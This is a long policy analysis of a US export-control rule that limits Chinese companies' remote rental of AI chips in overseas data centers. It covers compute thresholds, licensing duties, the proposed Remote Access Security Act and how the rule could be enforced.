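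It can be hard to tell whether a company counts as Chinese. A startup might move its headquarters from Beijing to Singapore while its founders and main shareholders stay in China. Sellers have to ask whether people or companies in China directly or indirectly own or control a data center's customers, which BIS says is meant to stop companies from avoiding the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". Holland & Knight thinks BIS may be expanding the idea of an ultimate parent to include control as well as ownership. If so, the startup would probably still count as Chinese.

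### What 12 million TPP buys

The limit is an aggregate TPP of 12,000,000, where aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of every chip in a group. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so Chinese customers can use up to 757 of them at a data center without exceeding the limit (12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96). A B200 has a TPP of 36,000, so they can use up to 333 (12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 = 333.3).

BIS did not convert the limit into hardware. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review did:

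| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The limit applies to a customer's total TPP across all chip types. A customer with 400 H100s (6.3 million TPP) and 200 B200s (7.2 million TPP) has 13.5 million TPP in total and is over the limit, although neither group would exceed it alone.

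This is not much compute for an AI developer. Renting 757 H100s for a year would cost about $15.6 million at the $2.35 per chip per hour that SemiAnalysis estimated for a one-year contract. INF Tech's cluster in Jakarta is about seven times the limit, and the 36,000 B200s that Aolani planned for ByteDance would be 108 times the limit. The AI Diffusion Rule's license-free allowance was more than twice as high, but it applied to a buyer's shipments over a year rather than to Chinese companies' access at a data center.

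The limit applies to the amount of computing capacity a company rents, regardless of how long it rents it. A Chinese company exceeds the limit if it rents 1,000 H100s for a weekend, but not if it rents 700 for five years, which provides far more computation. Short rentals from neoclouds could therefore require licenses that nobody could get before the job was due to start.

Law firms' accounts differ on whether the limit applies to each customer or to all customers combined. In WilmerHale's account, BIS counts the access that companies within the rule's scope receive at a data center, which suggests adding together the compute of all the Chinese customers. Katten describes the limit in terms of a single company and advises operators to track compute for each customer group. If three unrelated Chinese startups each rent 300 H100s from the same operator, each has 4.7 million TPP, but a cautious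 operator would count the combined 14.2 million.

### Linked sites and indirect customers

An operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's chips between buildings. BIS counts together "linked data centers", which are separate sites that share resources, balance workloads or copy data so that they work as one. A digital link is enough. If a Chinese customer has 400 H100s in Johor and 400 on Batam, and the operator's software assigns jobs across both sites as a single pool, the total is 12.7 million TPP and the operator needs a license. The definition seems to leave out two unconnected sites run by different companies, even if the same customer rents 400 chips at each.

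The rule also covers access through an intermediary. The developer whose engineers carried hard drives to Malaysia had rented chips through a Malaysian company. If those roughly 2,400 chips were H100s, they would total about 38 million TPP. A supplier that knew about the arrangement would now need a license to send chips to that data center, because the compute was for a Chinese developer, even if another company signed the contract.

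BIS goes further in the preamble, which explains the rule. As quoted by Holland & Knight, BIS interprets "for an entity" to include a non-Chinese customer that trains AI models for a Chinese company, takes part in such training, or provides models to such a company. The first two cases cover outsourced training, but the third is much broader. Read literally, it could cover a Singaporean developer that trains a general-purpose model on 1,000 H100s and licenses it to many companies, one of which is Chinese. In *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), Jones Day also interprets the requirement as covering models supplied to Chinese companies.

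The same rule repeals the AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights. A Chinese company that trains a model abroad, either with a license or on fewer chips than the limit, can therefore copy the finished model to China without another license, unless another part of the EAR requires one.

### What sellers must find out

The license requirement depends on the seller's knowledge, in the broad legal sense, and the rule sets out how sellers can show that they did not know. A company shipping chips or servers should find out how the data center checks its customers, including their ownership and control, and be able to give that information to BIS. If Nvidia sells to a server maker that sells to a data center, the data center's customers may be several contracts removed from Nvidia.

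If a data center operator can't or won't answer the seller's questions, that creates what BIS calls a red flag. The seller is then presumed to have "knowledge" of a restricted use and cannot ship without a license unless it resolves the doubt. Section 744.24 requires the seller to establish only who the tenant is and how much compute the tenant gets. That is much easier than working out whether a Chinese tenant's model would support military intelligence or weapons, which sellers had to worry about under the May 2025 policy on AI training. However, confidentiality clauses in cloud contracts may make some operators reluctant to disclose their tenants' identities and compute use.

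BIS can also require a license by telling a company directly that a particular shipment is too risky, as a second National Law Review article (2026) explains. The company then needs a license regardless of its own view of the customer.

### When a data center changes tenants

An operator might import 1,000 B200s for an Australian bank, lose the bank as a customer, and rent the chips to a company in Shenzhen. Although the chips never move, BIS treats the change from a permitted use to a restricted one as an in-country transfer. The EAR already cover such transfers, so the operator needs a license before the Shenzhen company starts using the chips.

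BIS therefore does not have to treat computing time as an export. Responsibility falls on whoever has the chips at the time. WilmerHale notes that this includes an operator that had no part in importing them, and questions whether BIS has the legal authority to extend responsibility this far.

Suppliers must warn their customers that the rule may apply. This duty is in section 744.24(e) and covers certain shipments made without a license, according to Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026). Katten adds that the warning must be in writing and mention BIS's guidance on checking customers. An operator that has received this warning will find it hard to argue later that it did not know the rule.

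### How BIS will decide

No license exceptions are available unless BIS creates one, and BIS will review license applications case by case. According to ChinaTalk, BIS has not listed the factors it will consider in applications under section 744.24.

Case-by-case review is more lenient than the policy on direct sales. If Tencent applied to buy B300s for its own data center in Malaysia, BIS would start from a presumption of denial. It would have no presumption either way if a Japanese company applied to install the same chips in Osaka and rent them to Tencent, though it could still refuse.

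### The exclusion for recommender systems

Section 744.24 does not require a license for compute that a customer uses only for a "commercial recommender system", meaning software that ranks, filters or suggests products, services or content based on users' past behavior. One example is the system that picks the next video in a TikTok feed. BIS exempted these systems because it considers them less of a threat to national security than advanced AI models.

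The system has to be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for that purpose. Anything that generates text, images, audio, video or software does not qualify. According to Katten, the supplier also has to send BIS a report with the customer's name, the aggregate TPP and a description of the checks it made. The exclusion probably matters most to ByteDance, and how far companies could stretch it depends on enforcement.

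Katten also found a contradiction. Under one passage of the preamble, data centers that serve recommender systems can continue for 90 days but then need a license, which would make the exclusion of almost no use to them. But the Bureau of Industry and Security restates the exclusion in the preamble right after describing the 90-day deadline. The text of a regulation normally carries more weight than its preamble, so the exclusion probably still applies. Katten still advises companies to confirm that before relying on it.

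### Licenses for five countries

Since 19 November, exporters have also needed a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within one of these countries. BIS sees a "higher-than-normal" risk that chips there will be diverted to buyers who could not lawfully get them. The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

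This requirement applies whatever the chips are for. A company supplying them to a hospital in Kuala Lumpur needs a license even if no Chinese company will use them remotely. When reviewing applications, BIS will consider the effect on US national security and foreign policy, the strength of the destination country's export controls and how well its government cooperates with BIS, according to the National Law Review.

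Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the transactions to BIS monthly. Each report must identify the companies involved and their ultimate parents, the destination, any further end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date.

The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones. Oracle can keep importing chips into Johor without waiting for a destination license, while an Indonesian operator with no Chinese customers has to apply for one. But the exemption covers only the five-country requirement, so section 744.24 still applies if Oracle wants to rent more than 12 million TPP in Johor to ByteDance.

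A separate license requirement applies to the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for deals that involve only preapproved entities, according to Holland & Knight. In July 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that the UAE government and certain companies could receive AI chips without a license, according to the agency's *News and Updates* page.

BIS also warns that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new license requirements and a lower status in the US export control system. Foreign companies that take part in evasion could face temporary export bans or be added to the Entity List, the US trade blacklist.

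The rule also makes it harder for chip factories and packaging companies to treat advanced chips as uncontrolled when the designer is from China or another country that faces a license requirement. It requires a license worldwide for certain data center chips if BIS has neither approved nor authorized their designer. As a result, TSMC and Samsung have paused some shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and phone makers such as Xiaomi, according to ChinaTalk, citing the Financial Times.

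### Three invented customers

If a startup in Hangzhou rents 500 H100s from a large Japanese neocloud that has no other Chinese customers, the chips total 7.9 million TPP and section 744.24 requires no license. If it rents 500 B200s instead, they total 18 million TPP and the section requires one. The startup might prefer the older H100s for that reason alone. Renting them could still require a license if they made up more than half of the total compute in a small data center, because BIS reads the 2023 rule as requiring one there, however few chips are involved.

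For example, a Shenzhen company might want to lease 2,300 B200s in Indonesia, much as INF Tech did. The chips total 82.8 million TPP, almost seven times the limit. If the operator has yet to buy them, its supplier needs a license both because the tenant is Chinese and because the chips are going to Indonesia. If the chips are already installed and another customer is leaving, the operator needs a license before the Shenzhen company can use them. In both cases, the Shenzhen company depends on the supplier or operator to apply, and that firm may decide a Chinese customer is not worth the trouble.

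A Chinese video platform rents 5,000 H100s in Malaysia and uses them only to recommend videos. At 79 million TPP the cluster is far over the limit, but the exclusion covers it if the supplier files its report. New chips for the cluster would still need a license unless the operator is American, because the requirement for Malaysia applies whatever the chips are used for. The exclusion is part of section 744.24, so it may not protect the cluster from BIS's reading of the 2023 rule if the platform is the only user.

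Suppose the platform sets aside 500 of those H100s to generate advertisements. WilmerHale says the exclusion applies when a data center provides computing power only for a recommender system, so the platform would seem to lose it for the whole cluster. Holland & Knight says it covers compute used exclusively for that purpose, so the other 4,500 chips, which total about 71 million TPP, might stay excluded, and the 500 would be under the limit on their own.

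### Ninety days for existing providers

A data center that was providing Chinese companies with a "significant" volume of compute before the rule must get a license within 90 days to continue doing so. The rule does not define "significant" here, but WilmerHale thinks BIS means the 12 million TPP limit.

According to Morrison Foerster, BIS filed the rule for public inspection on 16 November, and it was published and took effect on 19 November. Katten counts the 90 days from publication, which gives 17 February 2027. Some accounts get the dates slightly wrong. BIS's press release is dated 15 November on one of its web pages and 16 November on another, and WilmerHale's article uses the earlier date. An operator that counted from the 16 November announcement would arrive at 14 February and be three days early.

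The penalty for missing the deadline is vague. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warns that data centers that miss it will "face future export restrictions", which seems to mean trouble getting more chips. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify the prohibition that a license would lift. The reasoning about changes of use doesn't help much, because a data center that had a Chinese tenant in October and still has one in March has not changed its use. An operator that wants to keep expanding would have a strong reason to comply, but one with a full building and no plans to buy more Nvidia chips would have less reason to, unless BIS relies on its reading of the 2023 rule instead.

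Timing may be a bigger problem, because operators must obtain a license within the 90 days, and applying for one is not enough. ChinaTalk describes BIS as remarkably slow, with processing times that have risen steeply in recent years. Some operators that applied in November could still be waiting on 17 February, and would then have to choose between cutting off a major customer and risking their supply of chips. Applying would also reveal to BIS a tenancy that the agency may consider a past violation.

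Shipments already on their way on 19 November could proceed under the old rules if they arrived by 19 December. An interim final rule takes effect before the public comments on it. The National Law Review gives 19 January 2027 as the deadline for comments. That is four weeks before existing providers have to comply, so BIS would have to move quickly to correct the rule before then.

The Bureau of Industry and Security has posted an FAQ and instructions for the reports that the exclusions require, and it warns that the instructions may change. As of 5 December 2026, its news page showed no correction to the rule and no license decision under it.

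## Is new legislation still needed?

BIS probably doesn't need a new law to stop companies from shipping chips to a data center in Johor that rents to Chinese customers. Its authority is weaker over chips that are already there, and its rule does not cover chips that Chinese companies rent inside the United States. The Remote Access Security Act (RASA), which the House passed in January 2026, would address both problems, but the Senate has not passed it. Congressional leaders agreed in early December to add remote-access restrictions to the annual defense bill, so Congress may settle part of the matter there instead.

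### What RASA would add to export control law

BIS gets its main powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). As the law firm Freshfields explains in *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), ECRA lets the president control the export, reexport and in-country transfer of items, and the president has delegated that power to BIS. RASA would add remote access to the activities that can be controlled.

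The US House text of the *Remote Access Security Act* defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a network to access an item under US jurisdiction from a different location. The access must be purposeful, knowing, reckless or negligent, and the commerce secretary must determine that the use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

INF Tech's lease in Jakarta would fit this definition. The company is foreign, and INF Tech's engineers could use the Blackwell chips from Shanghai over a network. The chips are under US jurisdiction even in Indonesia. If the secretary made the required finding, BIS could demand a license for the rental itself, regardless of who had shipped the chips, when they were shipped, or whether the operator, Indosat, planned to buy more.

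The word "negligent" would matter little to INF Tech, because renting 2,304 chips is a deliberate act. It could matter to a company that uses an online service without asking what hardware runs it. The bill does not change the level of intent required in criminal cases.

RASA would extend ECRA's existing penalties to remote access without adding new fines. Willful violations carry up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, and civil fines can reach twice the value of the transaction. BIS could also bar violators from using controlled items remotely or providing remote access to them. A neocloud might fear that ban more than the fine, because its whole business is renting out chips.

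The bill would not forbid any particular rental. Latham & Watkins points out in *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) that BIS would still have to write regulations specifying which items need a license, for whom, and how it will judge applications. The Commerce Department would have to keep two congressional committees informed about planned rules but would not need their approval. It could presumably reissue much of the November rule with a firmer legal basis.

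### How the House and Senate versions differ

The Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) is considerably narrower than the House text.

| | House version | Senate version |
|---|---|---|
| Users covered | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people linked to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea |
| Items covered | Anything under US export jurisdiction | Items on the Commerce Control List, which includes advanced AI chips |
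| Services covered | Access through any network connection | Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) only |
| Where the user is | Anywhere away from the item | Outside the United States and away from the item |
| Required finding | Use "could pose" a serious risk | Use "has demonstrated" a serious risk |
| Expiry | None | 10 years after enactment |

The required finding may be the most important difference between the House and Senate texts. The Senate text's examples of serious risks include training models that automate cyberattacks, evade human control, or make it much easier to build weapons of mass destruction. Its phrase "has demonstrated" suggests that the secretary would need evidence of a risk that has already appeared. Such evidence could be hard to find for INF Tech, which says it develops AI for finance and health care. Under the House text, a plausible future risk would be enough.

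The versions also differ on which cloud services to cover. An IaaS customer manages its own software. With platform as a service (PaaS), the provider also manages the software environment, and the customer supplies data and programs. With software as a service (SaaS), the customer uses a finished product, such as a chatbot.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, argues in its brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate version should also cover platform-as-a-service. Otherwise, a Chinese developer that could not rent chips directly might train the same model on the same chips through a managed service. This seems right, since the bill would be leaving open an option that also saves the developer work.

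SaaS is a harder case. According to IAPS, the House definition appears to cover it, which could give BIS clear authority over foreigners' access to American AI models as well as chips. The commerce secretary has already told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a license to export its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals anywhere in the world. The letter relied on controls meant for military intelligence. Although it was unclear whether using a model over the internet counted as an export, Anthropic shut off access. IAPS does not conclude that Congress should exclude SaaS, but it wants any such power to have clear limits.

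### From the 2024 bill to the defense bill

The House first passed a version of RASA in September 2024, as part of a package of China bills described in Akin Gump's *Remote Access Bill Passes House* (2024). That version, which also mentioned remote access to quantum computers, stalled in the Senate. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a new version in April 2025. According to Latham & Watkins, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 51–0, and the full House passed it 369–22 on 12 January 2026.

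Two Republican and two Democratic senators, led by Dave McCormick of Pennsylvania and Ron Wyden of Oregon, introduced the Senate version in December 2025. It went to the Senate Banking Committee and had not become law when BIS issued its rule 11 months later.

Supporters also tried to use the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. Congress has passed it every year for half a century, so legislators attach proposals to it that might not pass alone. In June 2026, Lawler offered the House version of RASA as an *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), the House's draft of the defense bill. But the restriction that reached the final negotiations was in a different measure, the AI OVERWATCH Act.

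That measure originally had little to do with rentals abroad. According to Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), it would extend the ban on selling the most advanced chips to China for 18 months. Before licensing weaker chips, the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that the exports would not facilitate remote access by unauthorized parties. An operator in Malaysia renting B200s to ByteDance would have been largely unaffected, since it did not need a license to export to China.

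The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the White House added provisions to the bill in November aimed at Chinese access to US chips through overseas data centers, citing Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. A year earlier, the White House had backed Nvidia's successful campaign to remove another chip bill from the defense package.

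On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed to include the measure. He was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that McCormick backs the remote access language and that congressional leaders expected to release the finished package within days. Both chambers must still pass the package, and the president must sign it.

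Published descriptions of the revised bill conflict. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) say in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it would permanently ban both sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them. Eastland describes a sales ban of at least 18 months and says only that the remote access provisions aim to prevent Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips in overseas data centers.

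The effect of new legislation would depend on whether the final text bans rentals or gives BIS authority over them. RASA would let BIS decide which rentals to allow. A flat ban would presumably end the case-by-case review that the November rule offers to data centers with Chinese tenants, at least for the most powerful chips. RASA could also cover rentals inside the United States, which a restriction limited to overseas data centers would not.

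If Congress drops the provisions from the defense bill, RASA would have to be reintroduced, because unfinished bills expire when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. Its chances in the new Congress may be reasonable, because Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrat likely to become House speaker, has said he strongly supports the chip restrictions in the Senate's defense bill.

### Does BIS already have the power?

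BIS's defenders can describe the November rule as an ordinary condition on how people use controlled goods. American chips remain under US export jurisdiction wherever they go, and BIS has long required licenses for goods that would not otherwise need them when the buyer will use them in, for example, a missile program. Morrison Foerster classifies the rule's data center provision as an "end-use control". On this view, renting the chips to a Chinese developer is another use that requires a license.

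Critics can answer that BIS is regulating the rental of compute, which is a service, while ECRA covers items. WilmerHale writes that the rule appears to extend BIS's authority to the service of providing remote access, including when the provider is not American.

BIS's past positions support the critics. It had told cloud providers that its regulations did not cover computing capacity, and it had supported RASA. The bill's supporters were blunter. FDD Action (2026), the advocacy arm of a Washington think tank, wrote that BIS had "no authority to require a license" when bad actors trained AI models by remotely accessing controlled chips, and McCormick used the same words.

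None of this is conclusive. An agency may ask for explicit authority to avoid a lawsuit, even one it expects to win. McCormick's own announcement, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), makes the milder claim that ECRA "does not explicitly address" remote access. A senator's statement in 2025 is also weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018.

BIS has also adapted the meaning of "export" to cloud computing before. In 2016 it decided that storing properly encrypted technology on a foreign server was not an export, but that giving someone abroad the password or decryption key could be. Latham & Watkins describes the storage rule as a safe harbor for companies that use the cloud. The 2016 decision helps BIS by showing that an export can happen without a shipment. But a password lets its holder obtain the technology itself, which is different from renting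 a chip that stays in a data center.

A court would probably have to treat different parts of the rule differently. A server maker that ships new B200s to Malaysia is exporting or reexporting them, and BIS is deciding whether to license the shipment based on how the buyer will use the goods. ECRA seems to have been written for this kind of decision. BIS could therefore restrict the growth of the rental market even if it lost every argument about services.

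Chips that have already arrived are a harder case. If an operator replaces an Australian bank with a Shenzhen company as its customer, a court would have to decide whether the chips' use or user has changed, as BIS says it has. The operator could reply that it is still the user and that its use of the chips, running a cloud business, has not changed. Both readings seem plausible in ordinary English, so the wording of the statute would matter a great deal.

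BIS's position is weakest when a data center operator keeps an existing Chinese tenant, because it is hard to identify any transfer. Much of the roughly one million H100e that Chinese companies rent abroad is presumably in such data centers. For these, RASA would give BIS an explicit power in place of a doubtful legal theory.

Nobody appears to have challenged the rule in court as of 5 December 2026. A direct challenge would be difficult because ECRA exempts BIS's export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that companies normally use to contest federal regulations. A company could still argue that BIS had exceeded its powers under ECRA, either by suing or in its defense if BIS penalized it. Operators have a commercial reason to avoid both routes, since they depend on BIS's goodwill for their next shipment of chips.

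RASA would not settle disputes about leases that predate it. A company accused of an unlicensed rental in 2025 might cite the new law as evidence that BIS had previously lacked the power to require a license.

### Renting chips inside the United States

The clearest reason for new legislation is that the November rule doesn't cover data centers in the United States. BIS's announcement refers to data centers "in third countries", and the license requirement applies to chips sent abroad. A supplier or operator would need a license before a Chinese company could rent 334 B200s in Johor, but the company could rent 10,000 of them in Texas without anyone applying for one.

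Selling chips to a cloud company in Texas is not an export, and neither is renting them to ByteDance there, since the chips never cross a border. *Remote Access Security Act*, an article by the infrastructure vendor Introl, says that even a US data center owned by a Chinese cloud company can buy controlled chips, because nobody is exporting them to China.

Export law makes one major exception to the rule that an export must leave the country. Showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. An American engineer who gave a Chinese colleague the design of an advanced chip might need a license. But a customer who runs a program on the finished chip does not learn how to design or make one, so ordinary cloud rental is not a deemed export.

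BIS's May 2025 warning about training models for Chinese companies also applied to Americans and still gives BIS some leverage. But it covers only military intelligence and weapons of mass destruction, so it is much narrower than the limit BIS has set for data centers abroad.

Officials can also pressure providers informally, as they reportedly did before Oracle canceled Tencent's lease in Southeast Asia. An American provider might drop a Chinese customer in Texas under similar pressure. But officials have to know about the lease first, and no law requires the provider to tell them.

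Few reports describe Chinese companies renting AI chips in the United States, but the gap may matter more if the rule makes foreign capacity scarce. A developer that avoided American data centers because of surveillance might reconsider if it had no other way to get a large Blackwell cluster.

Both versions of RASA could close most of the gap. Latham & Watkins notes that US export regulations cover all items in the United States. Under either version, BIS could therefore require a license when an engineer in Beijing uses a chip in Texas.

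The House and Senate versions each leave a gap. The Senate version excludes users who are in the United States, so a Chinese company might station its engineers in California. The House version covers only foreign persons, and export law generally treats a company incorporated in Delaware as American even if its parent is Chinese. A bill would be harder to avoid than either version if it covered foreign persons inside the United States, as the House version does, and companies whose ultimate parent is in China, as the Senate version does.

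### Checking customers or limiting their compute

Congress could also require all cloud providers to verify their customers' identities without restricting which customers they can serve. The Commerce Department's unfinished 2024 proposal would have revealed who rents chips in Texas, but not who rents from independent foreign operators such as Datasection and Indosat.

The November rule partly covers those operators by requiring their suppliers to ask about the operators' tenants. But suppliers have to ask only when they ship controlled chips, and they don't routinely pass the answers to BIS. A general verification duty would produce more regular information. On its own, though, it wouldn't stop a provider from verifying Tencent's identity and then renting it 100,000 chips.

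The Cloud Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced in the House in June 2026, is less demanding. According to the news agency IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), it would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department. This could help a provider that is worried about a customer but unsure whether it may share the customer's information, but it would do little about a provider that knows who its Chinese customer is and wants to keep the business.

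The Chip Security Act, another of the measures headed for the defense bill, would require exported AI chips to have location tracking or some other way to monitor inventory. This targets smuggling, but it wouldn't reveal whether a Chinese developer was renting a chip in Johor, because the chip would still be where it was supposed to be.

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a more selective approach in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). Providers would verify only customers who use enough compute to develop the most advanced models, keep records on them, and report high-risk ones to the government. Egan and Heim see an advantage over controls on chip sales, because a provider can limit a customer's compute or cut off access at any time, while a seller can't easily take back a chip.

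BIS's 12 million TPP limit also exempts small customers, but it doesn't depend on how long they rent. A Chinese developer could rent 757 H100s and stay under it. Running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed for a year, those chips could train a model using about 9 × 10^24 operations, close to the 10^25 at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

A limit on total computation would account for the length of a rental, but it would be harder to administer because someone would have to add up each customer's use over time. A developer could also still divide its work among several providers, so that each recorded only modest use. Only an agency that received records from all of the providers, including those outside the United States, could see that the customers were the same company.

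## Can the restriction be enforced?

BIS can probably enforce the restriction against the largest rented clusters, because there are few of them and the companies that run them need more chips from Nvidia. Enforcing it against tenants that conceal who owns them will be harder. BIS could also undo much of the rule by approving most of the applications it gets. On 5 December 2026 the rule was a little over two weeks old and no penalty under it was publicly known, so the best evidence comes from older cases and from how companies and governments reacted in November.

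### From the chipmaker to the final user

A chip may pass through several companies before a Chinese developer uses it, and each has a different role and different facts to find out. One company sometimes fills two of these roles.

| Company | What it has to find out | Who can check | What a failure can cost it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker | Whether its chips will go to a data center that serves Chinese companies above the limit | BIS, which can ask for sales records | US fines and criminal charges |
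| Server maker | How the data center checks its customers and their owners | BIS and the chipmaker | The same penalties, and its supply of chips |
| Data center operator | How much compute Chinese companies get there | Suppliers, the host government, and BIS if the host lets it visit | Future chips, and possibly a place on the Entity List |
| Cloud provider | Who each customer is, who owns it and how many chips it uses | The data center and the hardware suppliers | Future chips, and possibly a place on the Entity List |
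| Final user | Nothing, because others apply for the license | The cloud provider | Its access to the chips |

The companies that BIS can punish most easily tend to know the least about the developer using the chips. Nvidia, for example, is American but may be several contracts away from that developer. The cloud provider that bills the developer knows much more, but it may be overseas, in Johor or Osaka. The rule gives the provider a reason to share what it knows, because refusing to answer its suppliers' questions can delay its next order.

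A server maker can learn a lot from the order itself. Aolani was operating about $100 million of equipment when it planned a $2.5 billion cluster. Any seller would want to know who was funding an order that large, if only to be sure of getting paid. Under the new rule, the seller also has to ask whether the tenant is Chinese.

Data centers can be a weak point in enforcement. Some operators, such as Indosat, own the chips in their buildings and choose who rents them. Others offer colocation, providing space, electricity and cooling for servers that belong to someone else. In The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, says colocation operators may have little idea who ultimately uses the computing power. Most operators have also signed confidentiality agreements with their clients, so an inspector who easily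 finds the building could still learn little from its owner.

A cloud provider is in a better position because it has to measure use to bill customers. A customer on a long lease pays for a stated number of chips, and one that rents by the hour pays for the chips and hours it used. Multiplying the number of chips by the TPP of each gives the total BIS wants. Establishing who owns the customer is harder. According to *Closing the Remote Access Loop* (2026), an article from the Washington think tank CNAS, providers probably already collected some customer information, especially about large users, but had no binding duty to verify it or share it with the government.

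BIS has little direct power over a Chinese developer that rents compute overseas. It can put the developer on the Entity List, but the list restricts supplies of goods, software and technology, and a company that only rents computing time may need none of these. Enforcement therefore depends on the companies that supply the compute.

### Why the main threat is to cut off future chips

BIS has no police powers in Johor, so only the local authorities can search a data center there or order its operator to switch off the machines. BIS can fine a Malaysian company, but it may struggle to collect the money if the company has no assets in the United States.

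BIS can, on its own, make it illegal to send the company more American technology. For a growing operator, that could be worse than a fine. Datasection ordered 5,000 chips in July 2025 and was running 20,180 by May 2026, which would have been impossible without steady deliveries. An operator that lost its supply would be renting out aging chips while its competitors installed new ones. It might also have trouble getting repairs.

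A cloud company's supply of chips can also stop quickly. In May 2025, US investigators asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company. By June, Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, according to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*. No court had found that Megaspeed did anything wrong, and BIS did not put it on the Entity List for another 17 months.

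The threat matters less to a company that doesn't plan to buy anything else. An operator that has just leased out its only building for five years may value the rent more than access to the next generation of chips. A company that exists to hold one cluster can also close, and its owners can start a new company. BIS can make this harder by listing connected companies together, as it did on 23 November 2026 with Megaspeed and six others.

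Malaysia then made that listing much more serious when its trade ministry had the national investment agency tell data centers not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). If Malaysia did the same to cloud companies that ignored the rental rule, the punishment would affect their existing clusters as well as future ones, because companies that rent space need it to run the chips they already have. It would work less well against an operator that owned its building.

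### Large clusters are hard to hide

A Chinese developer can't get around the limit by splitting a very large order among many data centers. Aolani planned a cluster of 36,000 B200s for ByteDance. Keeping each group to 333 chips would take 109 unconnected data centers, none with other Chinese customers. The chips could not work together efficiently on one large training run, because no fast network would connect the data centers. Inference is easier to spread out, but few companies would want to manage 109 contracts for it.

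Inspectors would also know where to start, because three sites in Johor hold about 94% of the overseas compute that ChinaTalk could link to Chinese tenants. The rest of Malaysia's industry is not enormous either. The country has approved 117 data center projects, 55 of them operating, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* reports industry estimates that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market. That half probably includes a lot of ordinary cloud computing that the rule doesn't affect.

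Investors may enforce the rule before BIS does. A lender that finances a cluster depends on the operator collecting years of rent, so it has to consider whether the tenant is lawful and whether another tenant could replace it. Katten lists lenders among the companies that should review their exposure to the rule. In Malaysia, financing deals were already slowing by mid-November. YTL Power, whose parent is an Nvidia partner, lost about RM5.5 billion, an eighth of its market value, in the week of 10 November.

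BIS had not yet released its rule, and investors were reacting to the Megaspeed scandal. But they had much the same worries: that one customer might account for a large part of YTL's business, that its contract might be unenforceable, and that nobody else would want the space. Samuel Tan, a property consultant in Johor, said later that month that investors had become more selective but had not left.

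Banks' caution could stop deals that BIS would never hear about. It could also stop lawful deals, because a bank can't easily tell a compliant Chinese tenant from a risky one and has little to gain from trying.

### Nvidia's limits on its partners

Nvidia can check the companies it supplies without waiting for BIS, and it increasingly does. It has told cloud partners to sell at least 51% of their services to customers from outside China and, according to Tom's Hardware, has cut the number of Asian companies authorized to buy its chips by more than half. Providers in Southeast Asia that want to become official Nvidia cloud partners must also use its Fleet Intelligence tracking software.

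The 51% requirement is much looser than the BIS rule. An operator with 36,000 B200s could rent 17,640 of them to Chinese companies and stay within Nvidia's 49% cap. Those chips would total about 635 million TPP, 53 times the BIS limit. At any data center with more than about 680 B200s, an operator would reach the BIS limit before Nvidia's.

Nvidia may have had a different test in mind, since a 49% cap keeps Chinese customers just below the majority share that, in BIS's view, has required a license since 2023. Nvidia has not confirmed or explained the cap, so this could be a coincidence. It is also unclear how Nvidia would measure a partner's "services". Chinese customers might provide less than half of a partner's worldwide revenue and still use every chip in one of its buildings.

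Tracking software is mainly useful for detecting smuggling. It can show that a server has left Johor or stopped reporting. A server that stays in place while a Chinese tenant uses it looks normal unless someone compares the tracking data with the operator's customer records.

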